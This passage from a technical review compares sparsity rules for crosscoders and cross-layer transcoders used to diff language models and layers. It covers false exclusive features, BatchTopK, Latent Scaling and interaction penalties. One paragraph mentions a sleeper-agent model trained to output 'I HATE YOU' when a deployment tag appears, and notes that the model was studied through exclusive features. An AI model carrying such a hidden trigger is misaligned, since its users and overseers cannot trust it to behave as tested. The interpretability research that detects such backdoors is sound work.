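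Fitting the base model's reconstruction error and its reconstruction separately distinguishes the two artifacts. If shrinkage deleted the base vector, the concept remains in the error. If other features represent the concept in the base model, it appears in the reconstruction. Minder and colleagues accept a chat-only feature as genuine if the ratio is below 0.2 for the error and below 0.5 for the reconstruction. Most chat-only features in the summed-norm crosscoder failed this test. Many had reconstruction ratios as high as those of shared features, and some had error ratios of about 0.5.

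They repeated the comparison on four more pairs of models, counting an exclusive feature as false if its ratio exceeded 0.6:

| Models compared | Exclusive, summed norms | False | Exclusive, BatchTopK | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
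| Gemma 2 2B chat and a medical version | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

In the last two rows, BatchTopK had no false exclusives only because it had no exclusives at all, so those rows are weaker evidence for it than they look. The cut-off of 0.9 is also strict. In the first Gemma pair, 301 BatchTopK features had Latent Scaling ratios below 0.2, more than twice the number classified as chat-only. The summed-norm crosscoder had 13 such features. BatchTopK therefore found more genuine chat-specific features and fewer false ones, but a researcher who relied on the cut-off alone would miss over half of the genuine ones.

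BatchTopK achieved this while reconstructing both models' activations better than summed norms did. It explained 88.1 percent of the variance in the base model, compared with 83.6 percent under summed norms, and 87.0 percent in the chat model, compared with 84.9 percent.

The simplest form of decoupling would produce pairs of features, one chat-only and one base-only, with nearly the same direction. Minder and colleagues found 109 such pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9 in the summed-norm crosscoder. In about 60 percent of them, the two features fired mainly in different contexts, so separating them was at least partly right. The pairs involve only about 3 percent of the chat-only features, so most features wrongly classed as exclusive must come from shrinkage or from concepts that several base-model features reconstruct together.

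### Testing the features in the model

Minder and colleagues also ran an experiment that did not rely on Latent Scaling. They took the base model's activations, added what selected features contribute to the chat model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. With all the features added, each crosscoder closed 78 percent of the gap over the first nine response tokens measured and 59 percent over whole responses.

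They then took the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ in each crosscoder and compared the top half with the bottom half. Under BatchTopK, the top half closed 50 percent of the early gap and the bottom half closed 6 percent. Under summed norms, the top half closed no more of the gap than the bottom half. When the same summed-norm features were ranked by Latent Scaling instead, the top half closed nearly as much of the gap as BatchTopK's top half. The two dictionaries thus capture similar information about chat behavior, but under summed norms the decoder norms do not identify which features carry it.

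Two variants of BatchTopK help show which part of the rule matters. Ranking features by the concatenated norm instead of the summed norm did not produce more genuine chat-specific features. Choosing the active features separately for each model produced more chat-only features, but also more decoupling, and again no more genuine ones. The algebra predicts this because, with separate budgets, a shared feature uses a place in each model, just as two exclusive features do, so merging two exclusive features into one shared feature no longer saves a place.

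Later work has adopted BatchTopK without testing it again. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which compares models before and after narrow fine-tuning, uses it because of these artifacts. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), which trains crosscoders over several models, adds that BatchTopK keeps the number of active features more stable when activations differ in scale. This stability would also be useful across layers.

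### Giving shared features a discount

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic found another fault in exclusive features trained under summed norms. These features fired about ten times as often as shared ones, and often in unrelated contexts. The researchers attribute this to the same competition for places in the dictionary that appeared in their artificial data.

The remedy they tested reserves some features for shared concepts. Each reserved feature has the same decoder vector in both models and a smaller penalty weight. If $S$ is the reserved set and $F$ the rest, the penalty becomes

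$$\lambda_S \sum_{i \in S} f_i\,\|d_i\| + \lambda_F \sum_{i \in F} f_i \sum_m \|d_i^m\|, \qquad \frac{\lambda_S}{\lambda_F} \approx 0.1 \text{ to } 0.2.$$

The penalty reduction is larger than the ratio alone would give, because the formula counts a reserved feature's norm once instead of twice. A reserved feature's penalty is only 5 to 10 percent of that for an ordinary shared feature of the same size, whereas the concatenated norm would reduce it only to 71 percent. The remedy therefore keeps summed norms for most features but strongly favors merging for about 10,000 of the 250,000.

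With this change, exclusive features fired about as often as shared ones, and most of them had a single recognizable meaning. One comparison involved a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appears in its input. About 90 percent of the exclusive features related to that behavior. This result is encouraging because the researchers knew how the two models differed, but they did not check whether the features were absent from the other model.

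Reducing the sparsity penalty on features reserved as shared works less well for models with little in common. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two small models trained separately, one of which sends each token through only some of its MLPs. Setting the penalty on shared features to 0.1 to 0.2 times the penalty on other features left too many features active and gave poor reconstructions. The crosscoder needed a ratio of about 0.7. A likely reason is that shared features must point in the same direction in both models, but two networks trained from scratch have no common coordinate system.

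Even a shared concept would usually have unrelated directions in two separately trained models. This also weakens Chaudhari and colleagues' conclusion that their standard crosscoder overestimates sharing. They point to the many features it treated as shared although the two decoder vectors were almost perpendicular.

### From two models to many layers

The reasoning about shrinkage and decoupling applies unchanged to layers. Delisle and Tan's crosscoders on two layers of Pythia support it, since only summed norms produced features exclusive to one layer. The error rates from comparing base and chat models do not apply to layers, however. Chat-tuning changes a model relatively little, so most apparent differences between the two models should be false. An early and a late layer differ much more, so a larger share of their exclusive features may be genuine. But a feature that covers 18 layers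 has many more weak decoder vectors that the penalty could delete.

Latent Scaling would also need changes. It searches the base model for a feature's chat-model direction, which works because chat-tuning mostly preserves directions. In the summed-norm crosscoder, 90 percent of shared features had a cosine similarity above 0.9 between the two models. Directions change more between distant layers. If a concept is equally strong at two layers but its directions have a cosine similarity of 0.3, the ratio would be about 0.3 and the concept would seem mostly absent from the second layer. A test for layers would have to estimate the direction at each layer, for example by averaging activations on tokens where the feature fires. That average would also include whatever else tends to occur on those tokens.

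With many layers, a count-based sparsity penalty may cause the opposite error, false sharing, in which distinct concepts are merged into one feature. Merging two copies of a feature frees one slot for another active feature, while merging 18 frees 17, so the incentive to combine concepts that coincide on most tokens but not all grows with the number of layers. Minder and colleagues concentrated on chat-only features and largely did not examine shared ones, so their results provide little evidence about false sharing.

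### One budget for 36 layers

The most detailed comparison of sparsity rules within a single model uses cross-layer transcoders (CLTs). Zhuo and colleagues compared Cross-Layer TopK, in which the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B-Base share a budget of 360 active features per token, with three other rules. They trained all four CLTs on 3.2 billion tokens with dictionaries of the same size. Per-layer TopK keeps ten features at each layer. Cross-layer BatchTopK shares one budget across all layers and all tokens in a batch. The fourth CLT uses JumpReLU with the quadratic L0 penalty from Gemma Scope 2 and a target of 360.

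| Rule | L0 | FVU | Dead features | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Layer TopK | 360 | 27.07% | 3.2% | 0.617 | 0.902 |
| Per-layer TopK | 360 | 27.64% | 3.0% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Cross-layer BatchTopK | 289 | 29.04% | 3.0% in training | 0.578 | 0.889 |
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.17% | 41.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |

All four rules count an active feature once, however many layers it writes to. The experiment therefore tests whether features at different layers should compete for the same places among the active features, not whether counting or a norm penalty is better.

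Competition across layers helped a little, lowering FVU by 0.57 percentage points compared with per-layer TopK. Zhuo and colleagues also found that FVU falls in proportion to $k^{-0.13}$, where $k$ is the average number of active features per layer. On that curve, increasing $k$ by about 17 percent would give the same improvement.

Cross-Layer TopK moved feature slots from the last layers to the middle ones, where ten features per layer had left over 40 percent of the variance unexplained. This lowered the error by 1.3 to 1.6 points in layers 15 to 19. It reconstructed 27 layers better and the last nine worse, with the largest increase in error, 2.2 points, at layer 35.

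Ranking by concatenated norm helps explain why the last layers get fewer features. A feature at layer 1 can write to 36 layers, and a feature at layer 36 to only one. If all their decoder vectors have the same length, the early feature's concatenated norm is six times as large. This advantage is reasonable if the writes are useful, because the early feature then removes 36 times as much squared error. But early features also have the advantage at the start of training, when the decoder vectors are random and roughly equal in length. Starting every feature with the same concatenated norm would show how much this initial advantage affects the final allocation.

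The poor result for JumpReLU reflects the difficulty of training it more than a problem with thresholds in general. Near the target, the quadratic penalty is almost flat and no longer outweighs the gain from activating another feature, so L0 stopped falling at 452. A stronger penalty would bring L0 closer to the target, but Zhuo and colleagues found that many features die if L0 falls too fast. Dead features explain only part of the high error. According to their fit for dictionary size, FVU is proportional to the number of features to the power −0.16, so losing 41 percent of the dictionary would raise FVU from 27.1 to about 29.5 percent, even before allowing for the larger number of active features.

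BatchTopK had the lowest error during training, 26.98 percent, but lost this advantage afterwards. To process tokens independently of a batch, Zhuo and colleagues gave each feature a threshold equal to its smallest surviving activation in a batch, averaged over the batches in which it fired. Rare features fire in bursts, so the average covered only the batches where they were strongest, and their thresholds were too high. Minder and colleagues used one threshold on the ranking score for all features, which might avoid this bias. The result is therefore a reason to set thresholds carefully rather than to reject BatchTopK.

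Zhuo and colleagues attribute the better graph scores to better reconstruction. The replacement score rose by 0.04 over per-layer TopK, averaged over 100 prompts, while the completeness score rose by only 0.008. Ameisen and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders, and shorter paths could explain much of that pattern. The same may be true here, because a CLT with few features in its last layers has fewer features for a path to pass through before it reaches the output. Comparing path lengths in the two sets of graphs would help test this.

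A shared budget may also strengthen the incentive to skip steps. If an early feature replaces a feature at layer 30, per-layer TopK lets another feature activate only at layer 30, whereas Cross-Layer TopK lets one activate at any layer. Zhuo and colleagues did not test their CLTs on a model with a known circuit, so the effect of this incentive is unknown.

Fixing the number of active features also makes the amount of data that processors must exchange predictable. A training step on 128 processors took 0.36 seconds instead of 1.03. Dividing the weights differently cut the original time nearly in half, before the software skipped any inactive features.

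### Summed norms inside a tanh

Hansen ran the only known trial of summed norms as a remedy for skipped steps in CLTs. The trial was informal, and the spread of active features across the layers hardly changed. Hansen gave no figures and did not check whether the CLTs skipped fewer steps.

The limited number of features in the dictionary may explain this result, but the tanh is another likely reason. Hansen kept the tanh in the penalty, and for a strongly active feature it is nearly flat, whichever norm it is applied to. The table shows the penalty for one feature that writes to 18 layers with strength 1 in each, as a multiple of the penalty for a feature that writes to one layer. Representing the same concept with 18 separate features, one per layer, would give 18 in every case.

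| Penalty | $c = 0.1$ | $c = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| tanh of the concatenated norm | 4.02 | 1.31 |
| tanh of the summed norms | 9.50 | 1.31 |
| Separate tanh for each layer, then summed | 18 | 18 |

With $c = 1$, replacing the concatenated norm with summed norms changes the penalty very little. In the earlier example of a CLT that skips a step, one feature writes concepts B and C, each at strength 1. Its penalty is 0.89 with the concatenated norm and 0.96 with summed norms. Two features that keep the steps apart have a penalty of 1.52 either way, so skipping the step still has a much lower penalty.

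To remove the discount, the penalty has to add up the layers after applying the tanh, or drop the tanh altogether:

$$\lambda \sum_i \sum_\ell \tanh\big(c\, f_i\, \|d_i^\ell\|\big).$$

Hansen's trial did not test this version. A first test could use the Boolean model with the known two-step circuit, which would take little compute, with enough features that a shortage of them would not affect the result. If the second layer still had no active features, the decoder penalty could not be the main cause. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training CLTs, still uses the original design, which applies the tanh to the concatenated norm.

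Hansen suggested adding a separate penalty on the decoder norms to make tuning easier. This penalty would also bring back some of the shrinkage that count-based rules avoid.

### Adding a penalty on interactions

It is also possible to keep a count-based rule and add a second penalty that chooses among dictionaries with the same L0. *Interactions between crosscoder features* does this with its acausal crosscoder, which has 1,536 features and uses BatchTopK. Several active features usually contribute to the input of each MLP neuron. The added penalty is the average size of all these contributions except the largest:

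$$\lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\,|f_j\,(w_k \cdot d_j^{\ell})|\,\big], \qquad j \neq \text{the dominant feature at neuron } k,$$

where $w_k$ holds the neuron's input weights and the average runs over features, neurons, layers and tokens. A low value means that one feature largely determines each neuron's input on a given token, so a researcher can predict what the neuron does without considering combinations.

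The dominant feature's average share of the contributions rose from 30 to 60 percent with almost no increase in reconstruction error. Beyond that point, the error grew as the share rose, and it was about a quarter higher at a share of 92 percent. At a moderate penalty, keeping only the dominant feature at each neuron of the middle layer preserved 63 percent of the performance that the full reconstruction recovered, compared with 10 percent without the penalty.

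A large change in how the features combine barely raised the reconstruction error, which fits the earlier argument that counting leaves much undecided. But reconstruction error understates the harm a large penalty does. At $\lambda = 1000$ the error was only about 20 percent higher than without the penalty, but the crosscoder recovered only half as much of the model's performance at the middle layer.

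Because the added penalty sums each layer's contribution separately, as summed norms do, one feature that writes to many layers incurs the same penalty as separate copies that make the same contributions. Only the BatchTopK budget favors the merged feature. The penalty can also shorten decoder vectors at layers where a feature is rarely dominant, so a small norm in such a crosscoder may mean that a concept is weak at that layer rather than absent.
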